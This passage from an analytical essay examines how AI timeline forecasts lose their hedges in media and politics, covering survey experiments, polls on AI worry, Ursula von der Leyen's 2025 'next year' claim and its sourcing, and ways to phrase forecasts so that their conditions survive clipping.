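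Taken together, the three texts modestly increased worry about unemployment. They did not change support for any of the policies, and they barely changed people's own estimates of when automation would happen. The earlier dates did not generally cause more worry than the later ones.

The University of California, Merced, where Menon works, garbled that last result in its press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Near the top, the university wrote that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about their jobs, which contradicts the paper's abstract. Further down, it wrote that only the *2060* date significantly raised worry about job loss. In a picture caption, it also called the job forecasts an "AI-takeover timeline".

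Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't show that the later date is more worrying, since the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is

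1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. So an earlier date might have worried an extra 3% of people without anyone being able to detect it. Combining the three groups that saw a date and comparing them with the control reduces the margin to about 4.6 points, which may be partly why the combined effect was easier to see.

Participants read one short text once. They didn't listen to a two-hour interview with a persuasive guest or see the same claim in their feeds every day for a month. AI was also much less capable in March 2024, and a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd to many people then. Someone who has watched an AI do part of their job might react differently today to a forecast for 2028.

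Still, the result suggests that a lost hedge may have little effect on public worry. If people are about as worried by a date of 2026 as by one of 2060, a newspaper that gives 2034 for a forecaster who meant 2031 has probably not changed how much its readers worry. Publishing the story at all may affect them more than the date does. A wrong date could still mislead someone choosing a degree or a career, but the experiment did not measure such decisions.

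### Other warnings about AI

Zhang had seen a similar lack of effect before ChatGPT existed. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition to globalization, as it might have if they had started blaming job losses on machines instead of foreign competition.

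One possible reason is that voters have no obvious party to turn to. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, though people widely expect it to transform work. When politicians don't offer competing plans, worried voters may not connect their worry with any particular policy.

Critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this by showing people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

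An American survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, supports the same conclusion. It asked people to rate several positions on AI from −3 to +3. A position focused on ethical problems averaged 1.4, and the position that AI poses a significant danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Support for the ethical position fell to 1.0 when its wording dismissed other risks as speculation, so some people apparently disliked having to choose. The position that AI should be sped up to get its benefits averaged −0.3.

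Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can show how a message affects people, at least in the short term, which the survey cannot. Neither study varied the date given for the danger, so Menon and Zhang's experiment is still the best evidence on the effect of timelines.

### When the public expects advanced AI

Surveys of what the public expects give very different dates. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on 1,026 Swedes who answered between June and October 2024, about a quarter of those invited. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AIMS survey, in which 1,099 American adults answered questions about AGI as part of a 2023 supplement. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its public panel about a narrower milestone.

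| Survey | Milestone | Public's median | People who said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | AGI, undefined | 2 years | Left out |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Human-level AI, undefined | 5 years | Left out |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Superintelligence, undefined | 5 years | Left out |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | AI that does all jobs as well as humans | Never | 72% |
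| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Superintelligence beyond human control | Never | 66% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that succeeds 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | Not reported |

The American respondents expected AGI three years before "human-level AI", which is odd because AGI usually means AI at about human level. The survey defined neither term, and some respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean something like ChatGPT, which had been out for about six months. The two-year figure is therefore poor evidence that Americans in 2023 expected AGI, as forecasters use the term, by 2025.

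The form of the question probably explains some of the gap between the countries. The Swedes first had to say whether AI would lead to each outcome, and only those who said yes gave a date. The Americans were asked how many years away each outcome was, although they could answer "never". AIMS used both approaches for sentient AI, meaning AI that can suffer or feel happy. Asked how many years away it was, 10% of respondents said it would never exist, but 24% said no when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, and another 38% were unsure.

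The Swedish question also covered every type of job, including physical ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that it resembles the occupations question in the big survey of AI researchers, which produced a forecast of 2116. Among Swedes who expected such AI at all, the median answer was much earlier, at 11 to 15 years after the survey, or between about 2035 and 2039.

The paper's abstract gives a different impression, that Swedes projected developments like AGI "beyond 20 years". Most respondents who expected such developments did not choose that answer. For AI that does all jobs, only 5.4% of respondents chose it, about a fifth of the 28% who thought this would ever happen. For uncontrollable superintelligence, "more than 20 years" was the most popular single answer among those who expected it, but their median was still around 15 years.

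Oddly, more of the Swedes surveyed expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that could do every job (28%). They may have pictured a superintelligence that could outwit governments but couldn't do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair. Or they may not have compared their two answers.

In the 2026 figures, the public still appears to expect slower progress than experts do. For the eight-hour software tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2030 and its median superforecaster 2028. But the public and the experts nearly agreed on the longest task that AI would complete at the same success rate by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4. One model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

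Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the public expected that to take until 2037, it expected the time horizon to double roughly every seven years, while Kokotajlo estimated in April that it was doubling every four months. The public's figures are medians of separate questions, so few individuals may have held exactly that view. But people seem to have based their short-term forecast on recent progress and their longer-term one on a general feeling that big changes take a decade.

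### The rise in concern

Americans became more negative about AI between Quinnipiac University's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

People were much less worried about their own jobs. TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses* reports that 30% of employed people feared AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21%. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) gave the 30% figure for Americans in general and called the nine-point rise "almost a 10 percent increase", although the relative increase was over 40%.

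The rise looks smaller over a longer period. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% in 2023. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press. Pew asked a similar question in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and the AIMS survey asked one in 2023.

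| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, May to July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

In the first column, concern appears to rise after 2023 and then level off. Without the people who were unsure, the "too fast" shares become 60%, 75% and 65%, and concern seems to have fallen during 2026. Neither trend is reliable, because the pollsters used different wordings and samples. Wording can matter even when the pollster is the same. In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Three weeks earlier, 71% of the whole public had said so in response to a similar YouGov question.

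Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. In the AIMS survey, 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought extinction because of AI was likely. People often agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so the gap between these figures doesn't show that fear of extinction almost halved. In the AIMS survey, 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% agreed with both that statement and the one about extinction.

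Jain's poll also found that the 27% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading issue. Roughly 7% of them named AI as one of their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. The title's "don't care" goes too far, though, because a voter's third or fourth most important issue can still matter to them.

### Did the podcasts do it?

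The polls can't show whether timeline forecasts caused the rise in concern, even though the forecasts became much more prominent over the same period. Pollsters interview a different sample each year, and anything that happened between polls could explain the change. They also have no comparable group of Americans who heard no AI forecasts that year.

Companies have built data centres, and 65% of Americans now oppose having one in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, none of which depends on when AGI will arrive. The same article reports that AI investors and executives have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

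More people have also tried AI for themselves. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Some of them may have been frightened by how good it was or annoyed by how bad it was.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the October poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job. He pictures "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. That idea may have come from a podcast, but it may also have come from a news report about self-driving trucks or a conversation at a truck stop.

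Asking people which podcasts they listen to would help only a little. If listeners to AI podcasts were more worried than other people, the podcasts might have worried them, or they might have started listening because they were already worried.

Some evidence suggests that timeline forecasts were not the main cause. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier, so the public did not feel better informed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. If forecasts of imminent superintelligence had been persuading many people, that average should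 have risen more.

Polls disagree on whether young people are more worried about AI than older people. Young people watch the most short videos, so they might show the effect of clips most clearly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, while CBS News (2026) found younger Americans less likely than older ones to expect job losses. YouGov found adults under 45 slightly more relaxed about the speed of AI, with 28% calling the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people.

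Forecasts can also reach people indirectly. A politician who heard an alarming interview might give a speech about AI, and voters who heard the speech would not know where the idea came from. Menon and Zhang's experiment shows that a warning can raise worry a little, and people have now seen many warnings. Timeline forecasts have therefore probably added to public concern, but we can't tell how much from the polls.

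### Crying wolf

Randaly's objection to the title AI 2027 was essentially a worry that if the date proved wrong, people would dismiss later warnings. Nobody seems to have measured whether missed AI forecasts have this effect on the public.

The closest evidence comes from research on weather warnings. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide over many imaginary nights whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes raised false alarms. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but slightly reducing the number did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing temperatures made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. This suggests that an occasional miss doesn't necessarily ruin a forecaster's credibility, and that giving a probability may help protect it. However,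 the participants got quick feedback on dozens of forecasts, while the public may be able to check an AI forecast only every few years.

The fable is also a poor comparison because its warnings came too early, whereas recent expert forecasts have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on a survey from late 2025, reports that AI's scores on difficult tests rose faster than most of its forecasters had expected. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, the median wait for AGI was 50 years in 2020. By February 2026 the median year was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That was two years later than the median a year before, but still decades earlier than the 2020 forecast.

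People who know only the boldest forecasts will have a different impression. Someone who followed Elon Musk's predictions would have seen most of them fail, and someone who read in January that an AI 2027 author had pushed back the predicted date of AI doom might have concluded that the whole field was backing down. If they then distrust every later forecast, they are blaming cautious forecasters for mistakes made by other people or by a journalist.

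Quinnipiac found Americans more worried about AI in March than a year earlier, so the January reports evidently did not reassure them. This is little evidence of how much they trust forecasters, because a person can dislike AI over data centres and layoffs and still think everyone who predicts superintelligence is a crank. Pollsters would need to ask about worry and trust separately, and ask the same people again after a well-known forecast date had passed.

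In 2024, Menon and Zhang told roughly 600 people that experts expected transformative AI in 2026. As 2026 ends, most teachers and nurses still have their jobs. The original survey could not show how individuals' views changed, but surveying the same people again would be a good test. Researchers could ask whether they remember the forecast, whether they think it failed, and whether they would believe the next one.

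## How timeline claims reach policymakers

Menon and Zhang's warnings about AI did not change which policies the American public supported. But a single official who believes a forecast can put it into a speech, a plan or a budget. Hearing a forecast, repeating it without its hedges, and changing a decision because of it are separate events, and each needs its own evidence. For example, governments often mention AI when they announce something they were going to do anyway.

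### "Already next year"

The best-documented case is a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws and proposes its seven-year budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), delivered on 20 May, she recalled that during negotiations over the current budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

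She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its money from the start, and less than 4% of the budget was available for surprises. She used AI as an example of how much can change within seven years, then turned to floods and heatwaves. Right after giving the date, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

The hedges would have helped this argument. The EU has good reason to leave some money unallocated if informed people disagree by decades about when AI will match human reasoning. It would have less reason to do so if everyone expected this next year, because it could plan for it.

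Von der Leyen had used a hedge three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect" models that would approach human reasoning within a year. In May she said "we" instead of "some", which presented other people's forecast as the Commission's own. Her deadline also became slightly looser, because a year from the Paris speech ended in February 2026, while "next year" lasted until December.

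Von der Leyen also did not say who had expected 2050. The date is a reasonable rough summary of opinion around 2019. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had in effect forecast machines that could do every task by about 2061, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI in early 2020 was 2050. But those forecasts were for AI that matches human abilities, while von der Leyen spoke of AI that approaches them, which should happen sooner. Some of the apparent shift from 2050 to 2026 may therefore come from comparing a harder milestone with an easier one.

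### Where the date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used EU rules on access to documents to ask what the claim was based on. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, the Commission answered after about three months. Scientists then wrote to von der Leyen, saying she had relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

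Amodei's best-known forecast from that winter is in a statement Anthropic published about the same Paris summit, though the Commission may have cited a different one. He wrote that AI would be like a new country of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". That would be a much greater advance than approaching human reasoning, so anyone who believed him could sensibly expect AI to reach the easier milestone in 2026. But "possibly" is weaker than "probably", and someone who thought 2028 or 2029 the most likely date could have written the same sentence.

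Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, a repost of a VentureBeat story, has a headline claiming that AI "will match" a country of geniuses by 2026. The headline omits "possibly" and the later of the two years in Amodei's forecast. An aide who saw only the headline would have missed both qualifications.

Huang and Altman gave von der Leyen's date even less support, at least in their better-known statements. In 2023, Huang forecast AGI in about five years, or roughly 2028. Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year, but he gave no date for AGI itself. "Approach human reasoning next year" reads like an average of what technology executives were saying at the time and is hard to trace to any one of them.

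L'Indipendente reports a fourth name, Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Neither the scientists' letter nor Combs's report for The National, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, mentions him. L'Indipendente's article links to the Commission's reply, which makes its account somewhat more credible, but it is a single report and does not quote what Bengio said.

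If the report is right, the letter left out Bengio, the only source who was not running an AI or chip company. That would weaken the charge that the Commission had merely repeated marketing, though three of the four sources would still be chief executives. It would not show that Bengio expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. He could have been listed for a much more general remark about the pace of progress.

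The ICCL noticed that at least one source link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A spokesperson answered that staff used AI under human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to search for a source. It is weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote the reply and no evidence that it wrote the speech.

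Officials may have looked for some of the sources after the ICCL asked for them. In that case, the list would show how the Commission chose to defend the sentence, but not necessarily what the speechwriter had read. The Paris speech is firmer evidence that von der Leyen's office had heard forecasts of this kind, because she gave it before anyone had asked her to justify anything.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

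*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) includes an extract from an open letter by 73 scientists, which the ICCL published on 10 November 2025. The scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They said the executives' claims were marketing, driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", and warned that repeating such claims would damage the EU's scientific credibility and feed a speculative bubble.

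They asked her to withdraw the statement, examine companies' claims more carefully and seek impartial evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* adds that this matters in practice because the Commission both regulates and buys AI systems. An official who can't tell a sales pitch from a finding will struggle to regulate AI systems or choose which ones to buy.

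The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year. A spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the Commission was saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The spokesperson said planning should therefore stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios.

The spokesperson's position is sensible, but it only partly matches what von der Leyen said. She did say "approach", and a system can approach human reasoning without reaching human level. But she also made a prediction, "we expect this to happen already next year", and the spokesperson defended only the general trend, not the date.

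Much of the coverage dropped the word "approach" too. The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* changes the milestone in its title but quotes her correctly underneath. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that she claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Walsh's *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem* (2025) makes the same change and dates the six-month-old speech to "last week". Combs described the speech as a statement about superintelligence, a word that appears in neither of the president's speeches.

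| Version | Who expects it | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2025 | Amodei | AI like a country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | "Some" | AI that approaches human reasoning | Within a year |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | "We" | AI that approaches human reasoning | 2026 |
| Lifeboat Foundation, title | Von der Leyen | Human-level AI | By 2026 |
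| MLex | Von der Leyen | AI that reaches human-level reasoning | By 2026 |
| Walsh | Von der Leyen | AI that reaches human levels of reasoning | 2026 |
| Combs | Von der Leyen | Superintelligence | None |

Walsh and the scientists wanted less hype, but Walsh's column gave readers a bolder forecast than von der Leyen had made. Her critics had less reason to be careful with the wording, since a more extreme claim is easier to attack.

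### A good forecast from poor sources

The forecast that the scientists called "inaccurate" has held up well. Within a year of the letter, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and produced hundreds of other mathematical results, and by METR's estimate it was also speeding up Anthropic's research. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score strictly, but on any ordinary reading AI did that in 2026, and in mathematics it went well past what most professionals can do.

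The sourcing is still questionable. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Commission had a way to tell which chief executives to believe. Someone who believed them as a rule would also have believed Elon Musk's failed forecast for the end of 2025.

But the impartial evidence that the scientists recommended would have misled the Commission further. In May 2025, the obvious independent source was the big academic survey of AI researchers, whose headline date was 2047. That date was for a harder milestone than von der Leyen's, but an official who relied on it would have concluded that little had changed since estimates of "around 2050", and would have been poorly prepared for AI in 2026.

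The scientists were right that the executives had a financial interest in early dates, but wrong to treat that interest as a reason to think the dates were false. Walsh, also a critic of the forecast, was more careful on this point. He wrote that what industry figures tell politicians is always partial, but that "it may be true, it may not".

### Whether the forecast changed a decision

In July 2025 the Commission proposed the more flexible budget that von der Leyen had argued for. Euronews (2025) reported that it would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leave a share of the money unallocated. Someone could cite the timing as evidence that AI forecasts influenced the budget, since the new structure came two months after a forecast date was given in May.

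The reasons she gave in July make that unlikely. Euronews reports that a run of crises, including sabotage of critical infrastructure and Donald Trump's tariffs, had forced her to ask national leaders for extra money partway through the budget. The May speech also relied mainly on past emergencies such as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and floods in Italy, with AI as one more example. The next budget starts in 2028, so AI that approached human reasoning in 2029 would have supported the case for flexibility just as well.

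*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such claims have influenced policy more widely. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The passage is good evidence that the idea of AGI had entered an official plan, but it gives no date, and "towards" commits the Commission to very little.

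They also list what they see as the costs of speculation. The Commission's own generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years and relies on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, which the Commission paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But the cloud spending came before the speech, and some of it before ChatGPT existed. An office chatbot and more data centres could also appeal to officials who think AI is merely useful and have never considered AGI.

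Policy decisions may even influence which forecasts officials quote. In Paris, von der Leyen mentioned the one-year forecast in her third sentence, then announced a €50 billion addition to the €150 billion that investors and companies had pledged for AI in Europe. The reasons she gave for the spending were competitiveness and Europe's place in the AI race. An official who has already decided to invest in AI has good reason to quote an early date, because it makes the investment sound urgent.

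Stronger evidence that a forecast affected spending would be a draft budget that changed after officials saw the forecast, or an account by someone involved in the decision of how the forecast date affected the budget. Speeches can't provide this evidence, because politicians choose their examples after they have chosen their policy.

Politicians can also overstate what AI does without making a forecast. Shrishak and Birhane quote a speech in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, endorsed Huang and said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. His claim is about the present, so people could check it immediately if he had said which kind of intelligence he meant.

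### Two reactions in Washington

In the same week as von der Leyen's budget speech, US Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read AI 2027. This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast reached a senior official, because politicians rarely say which forecasts they have read.

The interview is much weaker evidence of an effect on policy. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. AI 2027 had described the rivalry with China as part of a warning. Vance had already spoken against excessive regulation at the Paris summit in February, two months before AI 2027 appeared. Reading it seems to have left him worried about some of the things it warns about without persuading him to slow AI down.

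Opponents of regulation have also cited disappointing progress. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, posted on X that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He was already sceptical of AI regulation, so the apparent slowdown probably just gave him another argument against it. His verdict was premature. AI 2027's writers all had median dates later than 2027, so two more uneventful years would still have been compatible with their forecasts.

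Randaly had expected such dismissals after 2027, but Sacks made his before then. A policymaker who wants to reject a forecast can do so as soon as progress looks slow for a few months, particularly if the public version gives no range of dates to show what the forecaster would count as slow.

Officials sometimes receive a forecast with its conditions attached. In a later essay on AI policy, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely "if these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe how AI improves as developers use more computing power. A reader who doubts that they will continue can still learn what Amodei thinks would follow if they did. A speechwriter looking for a short line will be tempted to keep "a year or two" and leave out the condition.

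### What local officials told researchers

Interviews and speeches show only what a few prominent politicians choose to disclose. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a broader group. It covered 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

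| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same view, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Same view, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on regulation halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. There was also a lot of news about AI risk in spring 2023, including a widely publicised open letter calling for a six-month pause.

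These results are now dated, and they provide little evidence about timeline forecasts. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 and up to 2100, so an official who expected human-level AI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2090 could have given identical answers. The change does show that officials' views can move quickly. Many of them may have been reacting to a chatbot they had tried rather than to a forecast.

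The survey also suggests that convincing officials of a forecast may not determine what they will do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to support policies to deal with them. Officials of both parties worried about jobs, and 48% of respondents expected AI to reduce local employment, while 17% expected an increase. As a response, 76% supported retraining, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. People can accept the same forecast and draw different conclusions from it, as Vance and AI 2027 did.

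About 57% of the local officials considered it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt they did not know enough to make them. Many American councils and county boards now have to decide whether to allow data centres, and residents who object are more likely to ask about their electricity bills than about when AGI might arrive.

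## Ways to state and report forecasts without losing the hedges

In Paris, von der Leyen hedged a forecast with the words "some expect", but three months later she dropped them. Keeping a hedge often takes only a couple of words. It is less clear how much this helps, because researchers have tested most ways of preserving hedges on other subjects. No published experiment seems to have tested any of them on people hearing AI timeline forecasts.

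| Remedy | Nearest evidence about audiences |
|---|---|
| A number beside a probability word | Climate reports |
| An early, middle and late date | Ranges around British official statistics |
| The condition in the same sentence as the number | Caveats in health news |
| A clearly named milestone | Misreadings of rain forecasts |
| A link to the full passage | Readers' use of a linked glossary in intelligence reports |
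| "If" in the headline | "May" in headlines about health research |
| The speaker's past forecasts | Experiments with advisers whose accuracy people can see |

### Numbers beside words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings, listed in a table in each report. "Likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the table helps. The researchers asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and say what probabilities the writers meant. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open the table with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

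The table helped only a little. Without it, 13% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official ones, and with it, 19% did. This is a strict test, since an answer of 85–95% for "very likely" would not count as a match.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger comparison, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group had the words and the table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% of the second.

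Most people therefore still missed the official meaning, even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu told the reporters that some people's own views of the climate may have influenced their answers. The same could happen with AI, where someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could hear "70%" and remember a lower number. Even so, Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) found in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the format's benefits did not depend on readers' ideology or views on the environment.

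Forecasters can also use words the way people already use them. When Budescu and other researchers redrew the IPCC's definitions to match ordinary usage, the share of Australian and British answers that fitted the definitions rose from 26% to around 40%. Adding the numbers had about the same effect. A forecaster who means 55% should therefore say "slightly more likely than not, about 55%" rather than "likely", which people take to mean about 73%.

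People who misunderstand a word usually don't realise it, so they have no reason to object. This weakens one IPCC author's argument for keeping the existing terms, which was that policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), notes that researchers are united in criticising the use of such words alone.

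### Three dates

Forecasters can show how lopsided a forecast is by giving an early, a middle and a late date, each with its percentage, as the AI Futures Project did in August. Without the middle date, listeners tend to assume the median is halfway along the range.

Someone who sees a real chance that the event never happens may have no date by which they think it is 90% likely. The invented forecaster from the first section could give dates for 25%, 50% and 80%, so that readers can see the remaining 20% chance of "later or never".

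Forecasters may also give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about future AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been sure to be right, but the ranges people gave overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right.

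A forecaster's range, even a well-judged one, reflects only that person's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in its experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If the two halves are equal variances and the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, a range for the whole panel would be √2 times as wide as a typical expert's, or about 40% wider. A host with one guest can convey some of that disagreement by reading out another forecaster's dates for the same milestone.

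Comparisons also help people judge the width of a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave people an unemployment figure with a range around it. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain they thought the figure was. Similarly, someone who hears only Lifland's 43-year range may not realise how wide it is until they hear that Kokotajlo's covers about three years.

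### The condition and the number together

No experiment seems to have compared a forecast that includes its condition in the same sentence, such as "50% by 2029 if nobody slows down", with one that gives the condition two sentences later. The IPCC studies suggest that distance matters, because numbers helped readers more when they were in the sentence than when the same numbers were in a table.

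Health news also suggests that a hedge is more likely to survive in the same sentence as the claim than in a separate one. *Claims of causality in health news* reports a randomised trial in which researchers suggested changes to press releases, including statements about whether a study could show cause and effect. The trial could not confirm that these suggestions changed the news, because 15% of stories carried such a statement with the suggestion and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But when a press release did include a statement, about 80% of news stories left it out, and almost no stories carried one otherwise. A reporter can delete a separate sentence without touching the claim, but has to rewrite the claim to remove a condition from the middle of it.

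### A forecast in 25 words

Suppose the invented forecaster says this on a podcast:

> It's 2027. It could slip a few years, and if governments step in, I can't predict what happens, but programming is basically finished as a job.

A clipper would keep the first three words and the last four. The forecaster could have said this, in 25 words:

> If nobody deliberately slows progress, I think there's a 25% chance that AI will be able to replace a company's programmers by December 2027, a 50% chance by 2029, and an 80% chance by 2035.

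"My odds" makes clear that this is a personal judgement, not the output of a model or the view of the forecaster's employer. "Can replace" means the forecast is about when AI will have the ability, which companies may take years to use. "A company's programmers" is narrower than AGI and easier to check. Without "deliberately", the forecaster could excuse any miss by saying that progress had been slow.

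The condition comes between the milestone and the first number so that it is hard to cut. A clip that ends after "December 2027" still contains a milestone, a condition, a chance and a date. A clip that starts after the condition begins with "are 25%" and makes no sense. Someone determined to mislead could splice out the condition, but most people who make clips want a quick cut.

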